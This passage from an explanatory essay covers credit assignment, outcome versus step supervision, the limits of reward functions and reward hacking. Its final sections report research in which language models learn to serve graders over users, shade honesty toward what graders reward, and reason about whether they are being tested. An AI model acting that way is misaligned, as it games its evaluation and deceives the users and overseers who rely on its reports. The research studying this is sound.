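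This reduces noise at the price of bias, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. If it overrates one state, it will also overrate the states that lead there. Generalised advantage estimation, a standard compromise, adds up the surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The result estimates the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the next surprise and depends heavily on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, it uses the whole remaining return, with all its noise. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no discounting, a surprise 20 steps later has a weight of 0.36, and one 100 steps later, 0.006. Unless the critic's estimates for earlier states already reflect a late consequence, the early action gets almost no credit for it.

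Discounting also reduces noise, but less selectively. For the coin-tossing shop, the average gain from a fair price is $-3 + 6\gamma$. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.5, this gain is negative, so the program gets a less noisy signal that favors the wrong choice. *BLPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, compares whole runs by their undiscounted total rewards but discounts future rewards when comparing individual steps.

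Critics are hard to train for language models. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes them as resource-intensive and sometimes unstable at the scale of these models, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that their estimates are badly biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare. In some experiments, critics trained on final answers gave nearly the same value to every early step. The training may have been at fault, or the outcomes may contain too little information about early steps for any critic to use.

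### The critical horizon

Emadi (2026) proves a limit of the second kind in *The Critical Horizon*. The theorem concerns a process with $H$ steps and a pass-or-fail outcome. At each step the process is in an abstract state, such as "on track" or "in error", and the next state depends only on the current one. Two hypotheses differ only in whether step $t$ is sound or faulty, and the theorem bounds how many outcomes are needed to tell them apart.

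Emadi measures the difference between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and telling them apart takes roughly $1/\chi^2$ samples. Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the two hypotheses' states just after step $t$. Each later step can shrink this divergence, because different states can lead to the same next state. The contraction rate $\eta$ is the largest fraction of the divergence that can survive one step. It is 1 if no two states can lead to the same next state, and 0 if the next state doesn't depend on the present one.

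After the remaining $H-t$ steps, the divergence between the outcomes is at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$. Any test whose two error probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon$ therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

independent outcomes. The bound applies while $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1, and Emadi shows that some processes match it up to a constant. Leaving out the small correction for $\varepsilon$ and solving for the distance gives the critical horizon:

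$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

If a process switches between a good and a bad state with probability 0.1 at each step, a $0.5 + d$ chance of being in the good state becomes $0.5 + 0.8d$ one step later. The chi-squared divergence depends on the square of such differences, so $\eta = 0.8^2 = 0.64$. With $n = 10{,}000$ outcomes and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, the horizon is $\ln 2000 / \ln(1/0.64)$, or about 17, so only about the last 17 steps can be judged from the outcome.

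A $\Delta^2$ of 0.2 would arise if a sound step left the process in the good state 72% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. Seventeen steps later, those probabilities would be 50.5% and 50%, a difference equal to the standard error of a success rate measured over 10,000 runs. Ten times as many runs would extend the horizon by only five steps. Judging a step 50 steps from the end would take about 25 billion runs.

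The answer depends mostly on $\eta$. If it were 0.99, the same 10,000 outcomes would be informative about steps up to about 750 before the end. Emadi tested the decay on simulated chains with a known $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.7$, a simple classifier's accuracy fell to chance about 23 steps from the end, close to the predicted limit of 26. These simulations test the mathematics, but they don't measure $\eta$ for any real agent, and Emadi's calculation for a reasoning model uses assumed transition probabilities.

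This limit usually does little harm, because a step that can't be judged from the outcome usually has little effect on it. In the flipping process, an error 17 steps before the end lowers the final success rate by only half a percentage point. The limit becomes serious when a task has many steps whose small effects add up, or when a step matters in itself, as in safety supervision.

The proof also counts only the information in the outcomes. A learner that can see which of the two states the process is in can also use the transitions. From 10,000 runs it can estimate the flip rate at each step to within about 0.003, and it needs the outcomes only to learn which final state is the good one. It can then multiply across the steps to estimate the effect of a step 50 steps from the end, with an error of around 5%. A critic gets information from beyond the critical horizon in this way, but only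 if the learner can recognise states that recur.

### More rollouts or more checkpoints

A rollout is one run of the policy from a given starting point. Sampling more rollouts from the same point increases $n$, but the horizon grows only logarithmically with $n$. In the flipping process, 16 independent rollouts from each starting point would extend the horizon by about six steps.

Correlated rollouts add even less. If every pair of outcomes has correlation $\rho$, then $W$ rollouts are worth only

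$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, 10 rollouts count as 3.6 and 500 count as 5. In an experiment with a language model on school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 rollouts counted as about 2.2.

Rollouts sampled separately from one prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed, so this correlation across a set of problems probably arises because some problems are easier than others. It limits how much we can learn about average performance from extra rollouts. Comparing rollouts of the same problem with each other removes much of that effect, though the logarithm still applies.

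Feedback on individual steps avoids the decay, but the designer then has to decide how to combine the step scores. Suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99, independently. A reward that counts correct steps would average 99 out of 100, but if one mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the time.

A reward given only for fully correct runs matches the real goal but is hard to learn from. At 95% accuracy per step over 100 steps, a small improvement in the accuracy of every step raises this reward only 0.006 times as much as it raises the sum of per-step rewards. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and gradually shifting weight to full correctness as the policy improves. The PURE method, which Zhang describes, values a partial solution by its worst remaining step, so that good steps can't make up for a bad one.

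Emadi also automatically scored each step in 50 chains of reasoning. Eight chains gave a wrong answer even though the scorer marked at least 80% of their steps correct. In six of those eight, it marked every step correct because it checked the arithmetic and missed errors in setting up the problem. Those six cases show the weakness of the scorer more than the danger of adding up step scores.

Using checkpoints takes less work than scoring every step. Each check restarts the decay, so a step has to be traced only as far as the next check. If every step has the same $\eta$, evenly spaced checks are best, because the hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap. A 100-step flipping process with a horizon of 17 needs at least five checks, for instance after steps 16, 33, 50, 66 and 83. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, the worst-case error was 0.41 with even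 spacing, 0.69 with a random schedule and 0.77 with checks bunched near the start or the end.

If some steps blur the signal more than others, the best schedule places each check as late as the available data allow. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage customer journey, each of the first 11 stages keeps at most 60% of the divergence, and each later stage 95%. With 1,000 customers, the best schedule needs only one check, at stage 16.

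An intermediate check can save many times what it costs. Emadi gives figures for a chip factory with 50 stages, $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, where a final test costs \$10 a wafer and an inspection during production costs \$50. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lower bound for judging the first stage from final tests alone is about 13,700 wafers, or \$137,000. Adding one inspection at the midpoint reduces this to about 240 wafers and \$14,000, even though each wafer costs \$60 to examine. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the number of steps in the process.

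### When the final result is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reach a far more favourable conclusion about outcome supervision in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories is no harder with only each trajectory's total reward than with the reward for every step, apart from factors polynomial in the horizon.

The method estimates step rewards from the recorded totals. The learner looks for a reward function whose values, added up along each recorded trajectory, come as close as possible to that trajectory's total. It then fills in the missing rewards with these estimates and runs any standard algorithm that uses step rewards. The shop has only four unknown profits, one for each combination of customers and price, so the learner can solve for them using the accountant's totals for four suitably different years and the program's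 record of states and prices.

This works in general, which is surprising because errors in the fitted reward could cancel. The reward might be 5 too high early in a run and 5 too low later, and the total would still be right. Jia and colleagues use the Markov property to rule out harmful cancellation. What happens after a state doesn't depend on how the run reached it, so if many runs pass through the same state, the data contain many pairings of beginnings and endings. The errors can cancel in all of these pairings only if the total error before that state is nearly the same for every beginning and the total error after it is nearly the same for every ending.

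The error in the estimated return of a policy is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log N}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $n$ the number of trajectories and $C$ a measure of coverage. The polynomial factor is not small. To keep the bound fixed, going from 10 steps to 100 takes a thousand times as many trajectories.

The coverage number $C$ separates this result from the exponential ones. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy under evaluation reaches the pair at a given step to how often the data-collecting policy did. Jia and colleagues prove that this ratio is enough, whereas an older approach uses the same ratio for whole trajectories. Suppose the shop set its price each week by tossing a coin, and the policy under evaluation always charges the fair price. In a typical week, loyal customers and a fair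 price occur together a quarter of the time in the data and always under the policy under evaluation, so $C$ is 4. The exact sequence of 52 fair prices appears in the data with probability $1/2^{52}$, so the trajectory ratio is about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$.

Emadi argues that their theorem doesn't apply to long processes in which any step can fail, because $C$ then grows exponentially with the horizon. This is true if mistakes permanently change the state. Suppose the data-collecting policy makes the right choice 90% of the time at each of 100 steps, and a single mistake makes the flawless state unreachable. Only about 1 run in 38,000 reaches that state, so $C$ is at least about 38,000.

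But it isn't true of the flipping process, which has two states that keep recurring, so $C$ stays small however long the process runs. Both theorems hold for this process because they concern different tasks. Emadi's theorem limits how well outcomes alone can reveal the quality of one early step. Jia and colleagues guarantee that a learner that also sees the states and actions can find a policy with a high return, which doesn't require judging every step.

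In the usual token-by-token description of a language model, the state is the whole text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the two coverage ratios are the same, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Their bound can then grow exponentially with the length of the text. Step-level rewards don't solve this, because the worst-case number of samples for process supervision also grows with $C$. The guarantee is more useful when different histories lead to the same state, as in robotics, or when the designer can find a compact description of the agent's situation.

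*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for an agent that collects its own data. It learns from each episode's total reward alone in about $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $\varepsilon$ is now the allowed shortfall in return. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the lowest coverage number that any one source of data could achieve against all the candidate policies. When it is small, outcome supervision again needs only a polynomial factor more data.

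The two-stage method for recorded data can fail here because an agent that first fits a reward function to the totals, then explores where that function predicts high reward, can get stuck in a region that never yields the data to correct its mistake. The algorithm therefore fits rewards and values together and favours optimistic combinations, which lead it to try actions it knows little about.

Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems in which learning from only the total reward takes exponentially more episodes than learning from a reward after each step. The agent knows the transition probabilities, but the reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters. Known algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with a reward after each step, while any algorithm given only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. Outcome supervision can therefore fail even without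 a long delay, because adding just two rewards together can hide the structure that made each of them easy to learn.

### Training agents on long tasks

In 2026, many language-model agents train with group-relative methods, which don't use a critic. The best known, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the agent several times on the same task. It calculates each run's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the run's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two runs out of eight succeed, every action in those two gets an advantage of 1.73, and every action in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

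*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that GRPO was designed for single-turn tasks. On long tasks it has the same weakness as REINFORCE, because a wasted search in a successful run gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the program. Zhang describes a failure called the "echo trap", in which agents trained this way settle into repetitive behaviour because the signal is too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

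GiGPO compares the choices that different runs made at the same observation, such as the same web page, using the discounted returns that followed each choice. This is similar to pooling the shop's weeks with few customers. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that the comparison is unreliable when few runs share an observation or most of them made the same choice. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the comparison can also be wrong because two agents can see the same page after different histories, so the observation may not be the full state. That paper's method combines whole-run and step-level credit and adjusts their weights during training.

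Hindsight methods assign credit by comparing an action's probability among runs with a given outcome to its probability under the policy in general. If the policy makes a certain edit 20% of the time in some state, but the edit appears in 40% of the successful runs from that state, it deserves credit. If the two figures are equal, the edit was irrelevant to success. The probability given the outcome is difficult to estimate, because it requires either an extra model or another pass through the language model with the outcome supplied.

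Other methods score the steps directly. A process reward model is a separate model that rates each intermediate step, which Zhang treats as another form of credit assignment. Human experts can write the labels it learns from, but this is expensive. Math-Shepherd generates the labels automatically by continuing the solution several times from each step and marking the step as correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. VinePPO uses continuations during training in place of a critic. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a step, but only two of eight succeed from just after it, the step has lowered the estimated chance of success from 75% to 25%.

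Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change in the chance of success (the advantage), measured under any fixed policy, leads to the same best policy as rewarding the original outcome. They also prove that rewarding the chance of success after a step (the Q-value) can lead to a worse policy. A Q-value already includes everything that comes later, so adding Q-values along a run counts the final result many times. In a task without a fixed length, the agent could then collect more reward by staying in promising positions instead of finishing.

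The measured gains are real but hard to compare. SPRO, which scores a step by how much removing it lowers the chance of a correct answer, reportedly trains 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. VinePPO did better than the critic-based methods it was compared with on two sets of mathematics problems. In one study of multi-turn tasks, a standard method with a single reward per run failed to learn a good policy, while a version that assigned credit to each turn succeeded. Zhang surveys 69 papers but doesn't rank their methods, because their experiments differ too much.

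The results on mathematics may not carry over to agents. A half-finished proof is only text, so a trainer can continue it from any point as often as needed. An agent halfway through a task may have changed files, sent messages or bought something, and giving the model the same text again doesn't restore the environment to that point. Comparing different continuations fairly requires restoring it, which is often impossible.

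More data can't always make up for this. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions the agent takes, and the agent always succeeds. The records fit a world in which the first action always works and the second works only when the coin toss selects it, but they fit the reverse equally well. No method that uses only the text, the actions and the results can determine which action is better on average.

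In October 2026, *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* still listed sparse and delayed rewards, costly interaction and unstable training among the open difficulties. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that researchers respond to uninformative outcomes by producing denser signals for both training and evaluating agents.

Such signals can reveal differences that the final score hides. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long research tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro had similar overall scores (0.663 and 0.652), but GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks. But if the signals used in training and evaluation measure progress in the same mistaken way, an agent can improve on both without getting better at the task.

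## What a reward function can and cannot specify

A program that solves the credit-assignment problem perfectly still maximises only the reward its designer wrote down. If that reward leaves out something the designer cares about, better learning may make the result worse.

### Two kinds of omission

A longer horizon can make a profit-based reward account for some of what it seems to leave out. The shop's profit table has no column for customers' goodwill, but a program with a discount factor above 0.8 protects that goodwill because customers who leave stop buying.

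Now suppose the shop also owes its customers 2 a week in refunds, and refusing to pay has no effect on later sales. Paying lowers weekly profit by 2 at any price, so it lowers the value of every policy by $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 4 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A profit maximiser therefore refuses at every discount factor, and it gains more by refusing when the horizon is longer.

The owner can fix this by changing the objective. If the reward subtracts 3 for each week of unpaid refunds, refusing saves 2 but loses 3, so the program pays the refunds. The owner can also add a constraint that removes refusal from the available actions.

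Whether a longer horizon helps depends on the environment. Suppose a regulator catches one refusal in ten and imposes a fine of 25 a year later. The expected fine is 2.5, which is more than the refund, but discounting over the year reduces its value. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth 1.48 and the program still refuses. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it is worth 2.37 and the program pays the refund. The longer horizon helps here because the fine turns the customers' loss into a later loss of profit.

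### The reward hypothesis

The owner fixed the refund problem by rewriting the reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. This implies that some such rewrite always exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They then prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The reward depends only on the latest observation and action, and so does the discount factor, which may differ from step to step. If $u$ is the worth of a history, $t$ its first step and $h$ the rest, then

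$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s and 1950s.

Completeness requires the ranking to cover every pair of gambles, though it may rank two as equal. Someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates it, because they can't rank more of one against more of the other, even as equal. Transitivity rules out cycles. If a business owner prefers loyal customers to high profits, high profits to short hours, and short hours to loyal customers, no set of numbers can represent their goal.

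Independence requires that if $A$ is better than $B$, then a gamble that gives $A$ with some probability and otherwise $C$ must be better than the same gamble with $B$ in place of $A$. Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on an average can violate this. For example, suppose a shop owner wants the most profit but allows the shop to refuse refunds in at most a quarter of weeks on average. With loyal customers and the fair price, the shop makes 4 a week if it always pays refunds and 6 if it always refuses them. The owner prefers always paying, because always refusing breaks the limit. Now suppose each option has only a 25% chance of happening, and the shop otherwise always pays. The first gamble still makes 4. The second makes 4.5 and refuses refunds in a quarter of weeks on average, which the limit allows, so the owner now prefers the gamble that includes always refusing.

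Continuity requires that if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. An owner who puts customers' safety before any amount of profit has preferences that violate this requirement. Let $A$ be a profit of 60, $B$ a profit of 50, and $C$ an injury to a customer. No gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$, because any chance of injury makes the gamble worse than a certain 50, and with no chance of injury the owner gets 60, which is better.

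Bowling and colleagues added the fifth condition, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Putting the same first step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, but it must not reverse their order. An owner who only wants prices to stay steady violates this condition. After a week at the high price, the owner prefers another high week to a fair one, but after a week at the fair price, that preference reverses.

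Without the fifth condition, the hypothesis is true but nearly useless. The first four conditions are enough to give every history a worth, so the designer could reward each step by how much it changes the worth of the history so far. But calculating that reward can require a perfect memory of the history. The fifth condition makes it possible to base the reward on the latest step alone.

A designer can often meet this requirement by adding information to the state. For the owner who wants steady prices, the state can include last week's price, and the reward can be higher when the price stays the same. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same approach for a risk-averse agent. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. It tries to maximize the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and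 a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first amount always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. The best policy therefore depends on the first amount, so the state has to include it.

They attribute this case to the fifth condition alone, but a variance penalty also violates independence. A certain payment of 1 is better than a certain 0, and independence requires that order to hold when each is mixed with an even chance of 0. But the first then becomes a coin toss between 1 and 0 that scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, which is worse than the certain 0. Adding information to the state can reproduce the best policy in this one environment without making the whole goal expressible as a reward function.

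### The smallest task with no reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, can express in a fixed environment. They considered three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

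Their smallest example that makes practical sense has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. For the shop, the states could be summer and winter, which alternate regardless of what the shop charges. The owner wants a high price in one season and a fair price in the other, but doesn't mind which season gets which price.

Each season's price contributes to the return separately. A high price contributes $S_H$ in summer and $W_H$ in winter, and a fair price contributes $S_F$ in summer and $W_F$ in winter. The two acceptable policies are worth $S_H + W_F$ and $S_F + W_H$. The two unacceptable ones, high all year and fair all year, are worth $S_H + W_H$ and $S_F + W_F$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies worth more than both unacceptable ones. The designer again has to enlarge the state, this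 time by adding last season's price.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had none, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The check uses a fast algorithm, based on linear programming, that either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

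However, the algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who isn't sure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write one suitable reward. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, add that the goal can change once a system is in use.

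### Why proxies fail under pressure

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer still has to find it. Most designers settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the proxy in a way the designer did not want. In a case from 2016, a program trained on a boat-racing game kept circling to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race.

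Economists had studied the same problem in people. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A shop assistant, for instance, makes sales, which the till records, and handles complaints, which nothing records. If the employer pays a commission on sales, the best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{b_1 - k\,b_2}{1 + \rho\,\sigma^2 c}$$

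Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the values to the employer of one more hour on sales and on complaints, and $k$ is the time each extra hour of selling takes away from complaints. The denominator lowers the commission when the worker dislikes risk ($\rho$), when sales are a noisy measure of effort ($\sigma^2$), and when extra effort quickly becomes harder for the worker ($c$).

With $b_1 = 10$ and $k = 0.5$, the numerator is 6 if an hour on complaints is worth 8, so some commission makes sense. If the hour is worth 20, the numerator is zero and the employer should pay a flat wage, however accurately the till measures sales. A stronger incentive on the measured task does harm by drawing effort away from the unmeasured one.

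Reinforcement learning has the same problem, but the remedy of weaker incentives doesn't carry over directly. People do some work without extra pay, so employees on a flat wage still handle complaints, whereas a constant reward gives a learning program no basis for choosing between policies. A weaker commission has no direct equivalent either, because dividing every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. The nearest equivalent is to limit the optimisation, for example by stopping training early or keeping the policy close to one that already behaves acceptably.

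### When one reward can stand in for another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a designer could do without such limits. They call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise expected return under the proxy while lowering expected return under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more to the owner. A proxy that ignores differences in importance can fail in the same way. Giving 1 for each room is safe when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is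 worth 3, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can randomise. For example, under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9. The first policy is worth 1 and the second is worth 1.9, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

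Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite MDP. If the agent can use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards makes every policy equally good. The reason is that the expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. By adjusting its probabilities slightly, an agent can shift these counts in any direction the environment allows. Two rewards that rank policies differently must disagree about some direction, and moving that way raises one return and lowers the other.

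Looking only at policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because the same argument works within that smaller set. Looking only at policies that are almost deterministic doesn't help either. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't just the true reward in another form.

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, which is much weaker than showing that training will find it. The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which are usually harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. As evidence of actual damage, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments,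 the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which compares the trained policy with a base policy such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the choice of base policy. Suppose the shop owner's true objective is profit minus 3 for each week of unpaid refunds. A far-sighted profit-maximising program with loyal customers charges the fair price and refuses refunds, which is worth $6 - 3 = 3$ a week. Take the previous manager's policy as the base. If that manager charged the fair price and paid refunds, the base policy is worth 4 a week and the program counts as reward hacking. If the manager had driven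 customers away with high prices but paid refunds, the base policy is worth only 1, and the same program counts as an improvement.

### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to add a penalty term, as the owner did by subtracting 3 for each week of unpaid refunds. That worked because the owner knew the refund was 2. If refunds varied between 1 and 10, the program would pay the small ones and refuse any above 3. A penalty proportional to the amount would fix that, but many harms have no obvious price. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall.

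Some goals can't be captured by any penalty. The owner who tolerates unpaid refunds in a quarter of weeks wants the program to refuse exactly that often, since refusing is profitable. The program always refuses if the penalty is below 2 and never refuses if it is above 2. At exactly 2, both choices score equally, so the reward doesn't favor refusing in a quarter of weeks over any other rate. Bowling and colleagues cite Csaba Szepesvári's general proof from 2020 that a single reward usually can't replace a constrained problem.

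A hard constraint enforces the quarter limit without an exchange rate, so the program can't exceed the limit even when a refund is large. But if the limit applies to an average, the program could meet it while refusing the same customers every time, perhaps those least likely to complain. A constraint also covers only what the designer specified, so a program that must pay every refund claim can still hide the claim form. If the count of claims is only a proxy for fair treatment, optimisation favours exploiting the gap between the two, whether the count is used in a constraint or a penalty.

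A third approach keeps several rewards separate. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Separate rewards can express more than a single one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards, including the seasonal task that a single reward cannot express. In that task, one reward could count high prices and another fair prices, and the owner could require at least one of each per year.

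A pricing program that tosses a coin every season also meets that requirement on average, though it charges the same price twice in half of all years. The proof covers only deterministic policies. Separate rewards also leave the designer with a trade-off that a single reward would have settled. If one taxi policy is safer and another more punctual, someone still has to set an exchange rate or a threshold to decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth.

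The fourth repair is to learn the reward from human judgement instead of having someone write it down. People compare or rate samples of behaviour, and a model learns to predict their judgements. But people can judge only what they see. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned reward model wrongly rewarded this. A reviewer who reads the shop's messages without seeing its accounts might likewise rate a polite refusal highly.

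A learned reward is almost certain to differ from the true one somewhere, so the hackability theorem applies to it too. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before relying on it. Further feedback can also correct a reward after the first attempt. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the optimal policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but the policy may still fall well short of the best possible one.

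### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

Even a perfect reward would not determine what the trained system pursues. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviours earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favour either one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines, tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features of the environment drive how agents generalise.

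Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that in REINFORCE, the reward only strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action and has no further role. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or contain any representation of it. For example, a pricing program trained on profit might learn the rule "charge loyal customers the fair price" without representing profit.

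Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The pricing program would fit this description if it would falsify the ledger used to calculate its reward, given the chance. If it never tried this in training, no update strengthened that behaviour. Turner argues that we therefore shouldn't expect agents to value reward above all else merely because they were trained with it.

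A note added in 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. An agent that plans by predicting rewards and picking the action with the highest predicted total does, by construction, pursue its own estimate of reward.

The argument leaves open what happens when a policy already has a detailed picture of how graders work. Language models acquire one from their training text, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do that" like any other. This strategy has an advantage over narrow tricks because it can earn reward on many different tasks. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes the strategy more likely to emerge, and enough variety lets it dominate even if it starts out very rare.

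Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the strategy in real models. The team came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI. A model that serves the grader and one that serves the user behave identically when both want the same thing, so the researchers set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

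$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is a style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority. The first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader rewards $f$ and the authority opposes it. The second is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that simply likes the style would use it equally often in both cases, for a gap of zero.

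The researchers checked the measure on models with known dispositions. An open model trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. They then applied the measure to successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap trended upwards over the run, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat.

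The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The late snapshot's honesty depended far more than the early one's on whether it believed graders reward honesty or task completion.

These results measure how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, not how much a model reasons about it, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down. There is separate evidence on reasoning. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities training, models' reasoning about how they were being overseen was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the models believed they were being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The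 model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

The finding is compatible with Turner's account of how updates work, since a habit of serving the grader can be one of the computations that reward strengthens. But it undercuts the more reassuring conclusion that models trained this way won't organise their behaviour around reward. However, it comes from one training run without safety training, and the measure can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

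### Measuring what training selects for

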